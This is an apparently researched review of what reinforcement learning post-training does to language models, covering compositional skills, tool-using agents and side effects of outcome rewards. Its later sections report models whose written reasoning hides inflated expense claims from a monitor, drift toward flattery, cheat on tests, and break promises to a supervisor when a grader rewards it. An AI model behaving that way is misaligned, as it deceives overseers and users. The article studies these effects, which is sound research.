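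Training on combined tasks works more reliably. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used functions that transform strings of letters. After a model had learned the separate functions, reinforcement learning taught it to apply one to the result of another. It could then handle longer chains of functions than it had seen in that training. Supervised training on the same data did not have this effect.

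*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary mathematics. It joins two existing problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the other. Models trained on these pairs did better on chains of three problems than models trained on the original, separate problems.

| Model size | Trained on separate problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
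| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Part of the benefit may come from better feedback. A model is unlikely to get the final answer right without solving the first problem, so the outcome reward also checks an intermediate result. The scores are averages over eight attempts and do not show whether the base models could have solved the same chains with many more attempts. They are good evidence that training on pairs helps models solve longer chains more reliably, but not that it enables them to solve chains they could not solve before.

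*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds the same asymmetry. Training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills was not always enough for combined tasks. For tool-using agents, this would mean practising not just single calls but whole workflows, in which one tool's output determines the next call.

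How the parts of a solution fit together also affects what a model learns. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game of combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than in training and produce expressions with structures they had not seen. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones. They still struggled with expressions nested on the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c − d)), even when these had no more levels than others they could solve, a difference that a single average score would hide.

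### A missing method stays missing

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a model knew before reinforcement learning. Their problems used arithmetic modulo 11, with an unfamiliar symbol for each number from 0 to 10. Half of the problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and the other half gave the result and asked for the starting number.

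For example, if adding 3 to a number and multiplying the result by 4 gives 20, what was the number? Working backward, the model divides 20 by 4 to get 5, then subtracts 3 to get 2. Working forward, it has to carry an unknown x through every operation and then solve 4(x + 3) = 20. The forward method is easier if the starting number is known; otherwise, the backward method is easier.

The researchers trained three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with two to five operations, teaching one the forward method, one the backward method and one a random mixture of both. Each version solved about 80% of such problems. The researchers then trained each version with GRPO on problems with six to nine operations.

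| Methods taught before reinforcement learning | Accuracy on the longer problems afterwards |
|---|---|
| Forward only | About 60% |
| Backward only | About 50% |
| Both | At least 95% |

The model that knew both methods learned when to use each one. The others got better at applying the method they knew to the problems it suited, but made essentially no progress on the other type. They never tried the better method on those problems, so training could not reinforce it, even though the unsuitable method still earned rewards for some right answers.

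This is consistent with the studies in which models learned longer chains. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improved a known method when the training problems were harder than those used to teach the method. They regard longer chains as an example of such improvement. Their experiment shows a limit on inventing methods for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a KL penalty for at most 1,000 steps. A larger model usually knows more methods from pretraining and may combine them into something that looks new.

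### The strongest systems

In 2026, frontier systems trained partly with reinforcement learning solved open mathematical problems, including questions about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Nobody had written those solutions down, so the systems could not have recalled them. We therefore can't infer what the strongest systems can do from the failures of small models to find new strategies.

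The mathematical results do not show what reinforcement learning contributed. A new proof can combine known techniques in a new way. The system may have learned those techniques in pretraining, and reinforcement learning may have taught it to carry out a long argument reliably. The systems also benefited from other training and from a great deal of computation while working on the problems. To separate these causes, a developer would have to test the model from before reinforcement learning on the same problems, with the same tools and amount of computation, and compare how often each version finds a proof.

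## Do agents that use tools gain new abilities?

Trained agents usually solve more problems than their base models even when both get many attempts, whereas in mathematics the base model usually catches up. Researchers have found this in open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and in one larger model. The gains come mainly from recovering from mistakes and using earlier results well, with little sign that individual actions improve. The base models had at most 128 attempts per problem, so they might have solved some of the additional problems with more attempts.

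### Why more attempts cannot replace more turns

Suppose an agent has to find the nationality of the director of an obscure film. It has to search for the director's name and read the result before it can search for the director's nationality. If each attempt allows only one search, the agent has to guess, no matter how many attempts it gets.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines pass@(k,T) as the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each attempt has at most T turns. The paper estimates it with the usual pass@k formula, counting successes separately for each turn limit. When T = 0, the agent has no tools and the measure is ordinary pass@k.

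Zhai and colleagues prove that a higher turn limit never lowers pass@(k,T), since the agent can leave the extra turns unused. The proof assumes the agent behaves the same under both limits, but real agents may not. In their experiment, the base agent's success rate on one type of question fell from 31.6% with up to two searches to 18.6% with up to five.

A tool can also make problems solvable without any training. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove this with a task that requires the output of a random function. A model that can call the function gets the output immediately, while a model without it has to guess and has a 1 in 2^m chance of being right for an m-bit output. Tools also save tokens, because a few lines of code can check ten million cases that no model could write out one by one.

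Lin and Xu then compared Qwen3-8B, trained with RLVR to use Python, with the untrained model working in text only. Each model made 256 attempts at each of 512 hard mathematics problems. Of these problems, 15.4% were solved only by the trained model and 1.8% only by the untrained model. This difference combines the effects of the tool and the training. Isolating the effect of training requires giving the untrained model the same tool, as the three studies below did.

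### Five questions gained, one lost

Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. They used the same 200 training questions in two ways. One agent learned by GRPO, with a reward for an exactly matching answer, and the other learned by imitating one worked example per question. The tests covered three kinds of problem:

- mathematics problems without a tool, as a control
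- comparison questions, which need two searches that do not depend on each other
- two-hop questions, such as the one about the film director, in which the second search depends on the first result

The table shows how many of 100 problems each agent solved at least once in 64 attempts. When the search tool was available, agents could use it up to five times per attempt.

| | Base agent | Imitation | GRPO |
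|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two-hop questions | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the two-hop questions, the GRPO agent solved five that the base agent missed and missed one that the base agent solved. With one attempt per question, it scored 33.5% against the base agent's 36.3%, but it moved ahead at about four attempts. This is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics, where the trained model starts ahead and the base model overtakes it as attempts increase. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent can do.

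Five gains and one loss are weak evidence for that. If training had made no difference, each of the six questions would have been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.22. Adding the comparison questions gives ten gains and two losses, which lowers that probability to 0.04. This is better evidence of a gain on search questions in general, but it doesn't show a gain specific to questions that need a chain of searches.

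Both figures come from one training run. After 850 of the run's 1,000 steps, the agent solved 78 two-hop questions, only one more than the base agent.

Zhai and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by simulating new sets of 64 attempts from the observed success rates. The 95% intervals, 2 to 8 questions gained and 1 to 5 lost, overlap. The real uncertainty is larger than these intervals show, because the simulation assigned a success rate of exactly zero to every question that an agent had failed in all 64 attempts, although the true rate could be as high as 4.6%.

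The results for different turn limits also count against the idea that the agent learned to chain searches.

| Searches allowed | Base agent, two-hop questions solved | GRPO agent, two-hop questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 67 | 71 |
| 2 | 76 | 80 |
| 5 | 77 | 81 |

The GRPO agent's lead was the same with one search as with five, so most of these questions evidently do not need a second search. The model may already know the first fact, or, since each question came with only ten paragraphs to search, its first query may happen to find the second paragraph it needs.

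On the five questions the GRPO agent gained, the base agent usually found the first paragraph but then asked the same thing again, picked out the wrong name or wrote too narrow a query. The GRPO agent began with nearly the same search and then copied the right name from the result. It also kept the base agent's variety, averaging 45.5 different query sequences in 64 attempts, compared with 40.1 for the base agent and 14.7 for the imitating agent.

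Zhai and colleagues describe this mechanism as reweighting. Training makes the base agent's strategies that lead to right answers more common, but adds few new ones. Under their formal definition, expansion requires solving a problem that the base agent could not solve in any number of attempts, which reweighting cannot achieve. But reweighting can make a problem solvable within 64 attempts, for example by raising the success rate per attempt from 1% to 5%.

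The comparison between the two kinds of training is clearer. The GRPO agent solved nine two-hop questions that the imitating agent missed, and the imitating agent solved one that the GRPO agent missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.02. But the worked examples followed a fixed template filled in from the dataset's annotations, which may explain why the imitating agent's searches became so uniform. In mathematics, by contrast, imitating a strong teacher's varied solutions raised coverage.

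### An advantage that needs enough turns

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, ran a broader test. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on four kinds of task:

- FrozenLake, in which the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, in up to 70 turns
- DeepCoder-MT, in which it submits a program, sees the results of unit tests and revises the program, in up to 10 turns
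- BFCL, in which it completes requests by calling software tools, in up to 24 turns
- InterCode-SQL, in which it queries a database, in up to 10 turns

With the full number of turns, the trained models stayed ahead of their base models on all four benchmarks as the number of attempts rose to 128. Zhu and colleagues found the same with PPO and GiGPO, with two models from other families, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. This evidence is much broader than a change in which model solved six questions. But the curves are averages, so they do not show how many problems each model gained or lost, and a model that fails a problem 128 times could still have a success rate of up to 2.3% on it. The sampling settings also excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which may have kept the base models from finding some rare solutions.

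The advantage depended on the turn limit. The next table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved within 8 attempts, before and after GRPO training. The prompt always included the turn limit and the number of turns left.

| | A quarter of the turns | Half | Three quarters | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3 → 28.7 | 49.1 → 55.1 | 58.7 → 68.1 | 61.6 → 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0 → 29.2 | 43.5 → 48.0 | 47.3 → 56.0 | 48.3 → 59.0 |
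| BFCL | 3.0 → 2.5 | 15.6 → 17.6 | 21.2 → 27.0 | 26.4 → 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1 → 23.1 | 28.8 → 32.2 | 31.8 → 37.4 | 33.5 → 46.0 |

With a quarter of the turns, training improved no benchmark scores and lowered some. The largest drop was on DeepCoder-MT, where the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 42.8% to 31.5%.

Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible to solve in so few turns, which limits any model's score. Zhu and colleagues calculated that limit and found both models far below it. On the two coding benchmarks, a perfect first submission would solve any task in one turn, so impossible tasks cannot explain the losses there.

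### Better recovery, not better single actions

To test whether training improves individual actions, Zhu and colleagues took intermediate states from attempts by both versions of Qwen3-4B, half from each. In each state, they sampled 16 next actions from each version and compared the average quality. On FrozenLake, they calculated the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. On DeepCoder-MT, they used the share of unit tests that the next program passed.

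| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| States where the trained model's actions were better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, directly after an error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Base model's success rate when continuing after an error | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Trained model's success rate when continuing after an error | 51.3% | 38.5% |

In ordinary states, the trained model's actions were no better on average than the base model's. They were worse early in an attempt but better later. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.33 while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.10.

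These quality measures may undervalue some of what the model learned. With nine turns left, a rough first program can be a sensible way to get test results, but it scores badly if only the tests it passes count. Similarly, the best move for a perfect player may not be the best for a player who makes mistakes.

The researchers created the errors in the table themselves. On FrozenLake they made a random move away from the goal, and on DeepCoder-MT they had a smaller model damage the program. Agents' own mistakes may differ from these. A further test on BFCL avoids this problem by using 191 tool calls that failed in real attempts by the two models. The trained model corrected 41.4% of them in its next action, compared with 27.2% for the base model.

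Better recovery from mistakes would explain why the advantage appears only when the agent has enough turns, since each correction uses at least one. It is also consistent with outcome rewards, which give an attempt that goes wrong and recovers the same score as one that goes right throughout. GRPO therefore does not directly favor a good first action when there is time to repair a bad one.

### Plausible actions, improbable trajectories

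Zhu and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to take the same actions as the trained model. On Terminal-Bench, they calculated each action's negative log-likelihood under the base model, which is higher for less likely actions. It averaged 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own. The difference of 1.95 corresponds to a factor of about 7 in probability, but the two ranges overlapped substantially, so the trained model's actions were not unusual for the base model.

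Small differences in the probability of each action multiply over a trajectory. If each of 20 actions were 7 times less likely than usual, the whole sequence would be 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, times less likely. Zhu and colleagues measured the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the base model's for complete successful trajectories, including the written reasoning. This logarithm reached about 228 for trajectories written by the trained model and 26 for those written by the base model. A value of 228 means that the trained model was about 10⁹⁹ times as likely as the base model to produce the trajectory.

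The gap remained when they compared trajectories of similar length. They suggest this is how a trained agent can succeed where many attempts by the base model fail, even though few of the agent's actions are unusual.

The suggestion is reasonable, but the figure of 10⁹⁹ does not measure how much harder the task is for the base model. On average, any model assigns a higher probability to its own writing than another model does. In a trajectory of 5,000 tokens, a ratio of this size requires each token to be only about 5% more likely, which a change of style could cause. The base model could also solve the task through countless other trajectories, so measuring how often it succeeds requires repeated attempts.

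### Rewarding good actions directly

Scoring each turn might help if outcome rewards don't credit individual actions. Zhu and colleagues tested several ways to do this on FrozenLake and BFCL. On FrozenLake, rewarding each move by its exact value made the model's performance much more stable across turn limits, as did GiGPO, which compares actions taken in the same state. With a quarter of the turns, Qwen3-4B solved 38.4% of the tasks after GiGPO and 38.5% after PPO, compared with 28.7% after GRPO.

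On BFCL, where nobody can calculate the exact value of a tool call, the corresponding scores were 3.4%, 4.2% and 2.5%. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rate each action from 0 to 10, but even its ratings did not work consistently across tasks. Finer credit helped most where the environment was simple enough to give accurate information about each step.

BudgetMix instead leaves the reward unchanged and varies the turn limit during training. For each task, it picks a limit at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full number of turns. All 16 attempts in a GRPO group share that limit, which is included in the prompt. An attempt that runs out of turns scores zero. Under a tight limit, an early mistake usually leads to failure, so the final score contains more information about the early actions.

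The table compares GRPO with a fixed limit to GRPO with BudgetMix, again as the percentage of tasks solved within 8 attempts.

| | 4B, a quarter of the turns | 4B, all turns | 8B, a quarter of the turns | 8B, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 28.7 → 37.6 | 72.4 → 73.5 | 31.9 → 40.8 | 78.0 → 79.6 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 29.2 → 38.1 | 59.0 → 61.2 | 31.5 → 45.5 | 66.5 → 66.8 |
| BFCL | 2.5 → 8.5 | 30.2 → 30.8 | 3.8 → 10.5 | 45.0 → 47.2 |
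| InterCode-SQL | 23.1 → 28.9 | 46.0 → 47.5 | 27.0 → 33.1 | 49.4 → 50.4 |

With a quarter of the turns, the BudgetMix models also beat the base models on every benchmark. Single actions in ordinary states improved as well. The earlier losses therefore came at least partly from training the model under one generous limit and testing it under others, and outcome rewards don't inevitably cause them.

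### Two attempts against sixteen

*KARL* (2026) describes search agents that the software company Databricks trained from GLM 4.5 Air, a much larger open model. In each of up to three rounds, the current model made a large batch of attempts. A new version then learned to give those attempts the probabilities they would have under the best policy with a KL penalty. That policy reweights existing responses by their reward.

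One version of the model was trained to write reports on biomedical questions. A grader scored each report from 0 to 1 by how many of the required facts it contained. After three rounds of training, the average score rose from 0.66 to 0.85, and the better of two reports from the trained model scored higher on average than the best of sixteen from the base model. Databricks takes this to mean that the trained model can solve problems in two attempts that the base model fails to solve in sixteen.

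That conclusion is too strong, because a report can earn partial credit. If the base model's best report contained 80% of the facts and the trained model's contained 85%, the trained model would win this comparison without answering any question that the base model could not. The test set also had only 65 questions.

A second version was trained on single-answer questions modelled on BrowseComp-Plus. Of the questions that the base model failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model solved 37.2% at least once in 16 attempts. It had not trained on these questions, because Databricks removed every question that the base model always failed or always solved from the training set.

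Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model could not solve those questions. A model that fails 16 times can still have a success rate of up to 17%. If the base model's success rate were 3% on each question, it would solve 39% of them in a second set of 16 attempts without any training. Repeating the base model's attempts would show how much of the 37.2% is due to the additional attempts alone.

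The turn limit matters here too. The base model often continued to the limit of 200 steps without giving an answer. The median length of its attempts was 50 steps, and one round of training on both kinds of task reduced it to 20. In one example the base model used all 200 steps trying to confirm five conditions, while the trained model accepted an answer without confirming the last one, after 57 steps in one attempt and 7 in another. Some of the gain may therefore come from stopping in time. (Databricks also found that the trained model gave up too early more often.)

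The clearest evidence of what the agent learned comes from swapping models within an attempt. Databricks let one model search while another wrote the summaries the agent needed to continue when the text became too long.

| Model that searches | Summaries by the base model | Summaries by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 54% |
| Trained model | 46% | 57% |

Replacing only the summaries raised the base model's accuracy by 10 points, while replacing only the searcher raised it by 2. Most of the improvement therefore came from keeping the right information for later turns.

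### How small changes add up over many turns

The changes in these agents are modest when viewed one turn at a time. They copy the right name from a search result, correct a failed tool call more often or leave less out of a summary. Over a long task, such changes can have a large effect. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps a model can complete with a success rate of s if it gets each step right with probability p:

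H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right with probability 0.98 has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. With probability 0.99, the task can be about 69 steps long, and with 0.999, about 693. These figures assume that the probability stays constant and that any mistake ruins the task.

Neither assumption holds in general. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total by looking up one number per turn and adding it. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error. When the researchers put wrong totals into the earlier turns, the models, including larger ones, made more mistakes later.

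Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have optimized these models for right answers rather than for continuing the pattern in the text. But the models also did not see their reasoning from earlier turns, and removing the history also helped models that did not reason before answering, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning was the cause.

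Repairing mistakes can matter more than accuracy on each step. Suppose a task has 20 steps. Agent A gets each step right with probability 0.90 and never repairs a mistake. Agent B gets each step right with probability 0.88, but always notices a failed step and tries it again. Each retry takes one turn.

| Turn limit | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 8% |
| 22 | 12% | 50% |
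| 25 | 12% | 93% |

Agent B is worse at single steps and under the tightest turn limit, but much better with a few spare turns. Zhu and colleagues measured this same pattern. The effect is smaller in practice because real agents repair far fewer of their mistakes than agent B does.

On a 100-step task, agent A would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. Agent B would succeed in about 95% of attempts with 120 turns. If each agent made 64 attempts, the difference would almost certainly look like a new ability, although agent B has only learned to try again.

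## Which other habits are reinforced along with success?

Outcome rewards can reinforce unnecessary reasoning, stray text, and a tendency to do whatever the grader rewards. GRPO gives every token of a successful attempt the same credit, so anything that tends to accompany success can become more common, even if it did not help. This matters because the people who oversee these models often read their written reasoning to find out why they acted as they did, and test their behaviour to predict what they will do later. Most of the measurements come from models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, but one study examined OpenAI's o3.

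### Reasoning that the model no longer needs

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a post on an online forum, argues that much of a trained model's reasoning is left over from training, like a vestigial organ. Its main example is a model rewarded for approving or rejecting loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans.

Early in training, the model may approve a Canadian applicant by chance after writing about their savings. The update reinforces both the decision and the text about savings. Later, the model learns to base its answer directly on nationality. The text about savings no longer makes a difference, but nothing removes it, because all of GRPO's advantages are zero once every attempt at a prompt succeeds.

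The researcher Andy Arditi tested this by making a trained model skip its reasoning and answer at once.

| | Decisions that followed the hidden rule |
|---|---|
| With reasoning | 99.5% |
| Without reasoning, same instructions | 73.6% |
| Without reasoning, instructions that ask only for a decision | 81.3% |

The post concludes that the model can do most of the task without writing out its reasoning, and attributes the drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar format. But even in the better of the two tests without reasoning, the error rate rose from 0.5% to 18.7%, so the written reasoning may still have helped.

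The same process can make a model's explanations misleading. In one version of the task, the hidden rule was to approve applicants with a negative net income. When an untrained model mentions income, it usually treats a high income as a reason to approve, which is wrong under this rule. Attempts that ignore or play down income therefore get more reward, so training makes them more common, and the model ends up following a rule about income while its explanations focus on something else.

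Readers of the post argued that a length penalty would probably remove useless text. The author accepts this, though the penalty could also push the model to pack its reasoning into fewer, less readable words. Readers also objected that some of the post's other examples involved unfamiliar inputs or penalties on the reasoning itself, so they do not show what outcome rewards do alone. Another objection was that a model cannot produce a 20-line proof without intermediate steps. The author replied that the model might work out five lines at a time internally and still write all twenty, but this is a conjecture.

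Another reader described a model that received more reward for larger expense claims and was penalized for openly planning to lie. It wrote innocent-looking reasoning but still inflated its claims, so someone who monitored only the reasoning would have missed the problem. The model kept inflating its claims when the reader deleted the reasoning.

### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 kinds of puzzle with two measures:

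- **Causal importance of reasoning (CIR).** The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token and calculate how likely the model is to give its final answer at that point. CIR is the average divergence between these probabilities and the probability after the full reasoning. It is zero if the model is just as likely to give the answer before reasoning as afterwards.
- **Sufficiency of reasoning (SR).** A second model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the reasoning with the answer removed and tries to work out the answer, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of cases in which its two answers agree.

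Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. In the main experiments, which used the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

A model that finds the answer in its first line and spends the rest of its reasoning checking it would have a low CIR, so a low CIR does not prove that the reasoning is useless. Yu and colleagues therefore trained the model again, this time to answer without reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, direct answering did about as well as reasoning, averaging 5 points higher. On the other tasks, reasoning was 18 points better. The model could therefore learn the first group of tasks without written reasoning.

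This also limits the earlier argument by Wen and colleagues that rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning. Their proof assumes that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning. If the answer does not depend on the written reasoning, both lead to right answers equally often, and the reward favours neither.

Many of these puzzles are short, such as rotating a matrix, so the results may not apply to long proofs or agent tasks. The results also depend on how training starts. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, the researchers first had the model imitate 64 explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini. After RLVR, CIR was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, SR was about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1, and accuracy was also higher.

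Adding either one to the reward also raised both measures, without reducing accuracy. A model could exploit a reward for SR by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question before scoring.

### Nonsense in correct answers

Outcome rewards can reinforce nonsense as well as unneeded reasoning. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model starts a geometry problem with a broken table, fragments of formulas, some Korean and the phrase "You're absolutely right". It then restates the problem and gives the correct answer, 100. Every token, including the nonsense, received an advantage of +2.65, the value for a single success in a group of eight.

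Over many attempts, text that has no effect on success should get as much negative credit as positive credit. But a particular string of nonsense may occur only once, in a successful attempt, so no failed attempt offsets its reward.

Lou and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 mark errors in successful attempts by a 1.7-billion-parameter model during its first 50 GRPO updates. Claude marked between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint they examined. These counts show that faulty tokens keep receiving positive credit, but not that training makes them more common.

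Their remedy, TACO, reduces the positive credit of tokens that are unusually improbable in context. It flags a token if its probability p satisfies

p < 0.01 × e^(−H)

where H is the model's entropy at that point. If the model is almost certain of the next token, the threshold is close to 1%. If it is choosing among 100 equally likely tokens, the threshold is 0.01%. A token with a probability of 0.1% is therefore suspicious in the first case and acceptable in the second. Flagged tokens lose up to 90% of their positive credit, and penalties in failed attempts stay the same.

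TACO raised average scores over eight benchmarks by 2.2 to 3.2 points compared with GRPO on four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. In a separate test with the smallest model, TACO scored 31.7. Reducing the credit of randomly chosen tokens by the same amount gave 27.0, so the choice of tokens matters. Removing all positive credit from the flagged tokens gave 29.1, which suggests that some improbable tokens are worth learning. These tests covered mathematics and science questions, not tool use.

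### Traits that accompany reward

Broader habits can spread in the same way. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe natural selection. For a trait that one can recognise in a response, the equation is

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies the response's probability. The covariance is positive if responses with the trait gain more probability than others.

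Suppose a model has ten equally likely responses, and flattery appears in three of the five right ones and one of the five wrong ones. If an update multiplies the probability of each right response by 1.1 and of each wrong one by 0.9, the probability of flattery rises from 40% to 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 42%, even though the reward does not depend on flattery.

Soubki and colleagues first confirmed the equation in a simulation without a language model. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on four-option arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestions were right during training, then tested the models with wrong suggestions.

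Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training. The Price equation matched the measured changes to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means always following the suggestion.

In this experiment, though, the trait was a useful shortcut, because following suggestions that are right half the time earns twice as much reward as guessing among four options. A second experiment is closer to a case where traits merely accompany reward. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 patterns of internal activity in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model as it learned school mathematics. Patterns generally became stronger if they initially correlated with correct answers and weaker if they correlated with wrong ones.

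The equation can account for a change after it happens, but it cannot by itself predict where training will lead, because calculating ω requires the updated model.

### Why the starting point matters

When several behaviours earn a reward, the model's tendencies before training affect which one becomes most common. The research group Geodesic shows this in a toy model with a single task and a few possible behaviours. The gradient on each behaviour's logit is its probability times its advantage, so the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours increases its lead, as solution method A did in the earlier example.

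A common behaviour can also be reinforced more than one that earns a higher reward. In one of Geodesic's cases, honest attempts earn 0.8 on average because the model cannot solve every task, cheating always earns 1, and a third option earns nothing. The table applies the rule to three hypothetical policies.

| Policy | Honest | Cheating | Failing | Average reward | Push on honest | Push on cheating |
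|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, cheating rare | 20% | 2% | 78% | 0.180 | +0.124 | +0.016 |
| Start, both equally common | 11% | 11% | 78% | 0.198 | +0.066 | +0.088 |
| Later, no failures left | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0.802 | −0.002 | +0.002 |

In the first row, the push on honest work is 0.20 × (0.8 − 0.18) = 0.124, more than seven times the push on cheating, so honest work spreads first. In the last row, the average reward is slightly higher than an honest attempt earns, so training starts to replace honest work with cheating. In this toy model, cheating always replaces honest work eventually, and making cheating rare beforehand only delays this.

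Geodesic applies the same reasoning to motives. A model might complete tasks because the user wants them done or because they earn reward. If both motives lead to the same actions in training, they earn the same reward, and the one that was more common at the start tends to become dominant. The training curves look identical, and the difference appears only in new situations. Geodesic stresses that none of this proves that language models behave the same way.

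Chance also plays a part, since a behaviour that happens to appear in the first few batches gets a head start. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) reports 60 training runs that started from the same 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen, but trained versions gave other identities, including Llama-3 and the "Guardian Angel of China". However, the model chose its own rewards here, which allowed far more drift than a verifier would.

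### Doing what the grader rewards

One general way to earn reward is to work out what the grader wants and do that. This is hard to detect, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers behave alike whenever the two want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them as follows:

1. They train a copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite.
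2. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare their code. If the style changes with the grader's preference, the model is following the grader.

The documents have to put the two in conflict, because in early tests with only one stated preference, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified which group a version had been trained to please, but on three of four tests it failed to show that the version trained to please users favored users over graders.

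They then applied it to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

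Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Preferences in the documents | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | 24% | 9% |
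| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as after it saw the first set, so the first set did not make it less honest. The second set made it much more honest, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the opposite. Its honesty therefore depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. Good behaviour in a safety test may likewise reflect what a model expects the test to reward, and may not continue when nobody is grading.

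These measurements come from a real training run, but only one. Højmark and colleagues examined whether later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, or recall them more often because they reason for longer. They found that neither explanation accounted for the change.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. The difference could come from the model, its training tasks or details of the replication. At the least, it counts against the idea that RLVR always makes a model follow the grader.

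The behavior a model learns for its reward may matter more. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. The grader's preference had an average effect of 86 percentage points on one coding style in this version, compared with 33 in the original model. The same kind of training raised the effect from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

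### Why more varied training might favour it

Developers train models on many kinds of task so that they learn general skills. *Physics of RL*, a post with a toy model of training, suggests that this variety could also favour reasoning about the grader. In the toy model, each attempt uses either such reasoning or a skill specific to the task. Reasoning about the grader spreads if it earns more reward at first, or if it improves quickly enough to catch up.

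Variety matters because practice can transfer between tasks. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts. If they are split evenly among 10 kinds of task, each task-specific skill is practiced in 1,000 attempts, but with 1,000 kinds that falls to 10. A strategy that works on every task can be practiced in all 10,000 attempts in both cases. In the toy model, sufficiently varied training can therefore make reasoning about the grader dominant, even if it is very rare at first.

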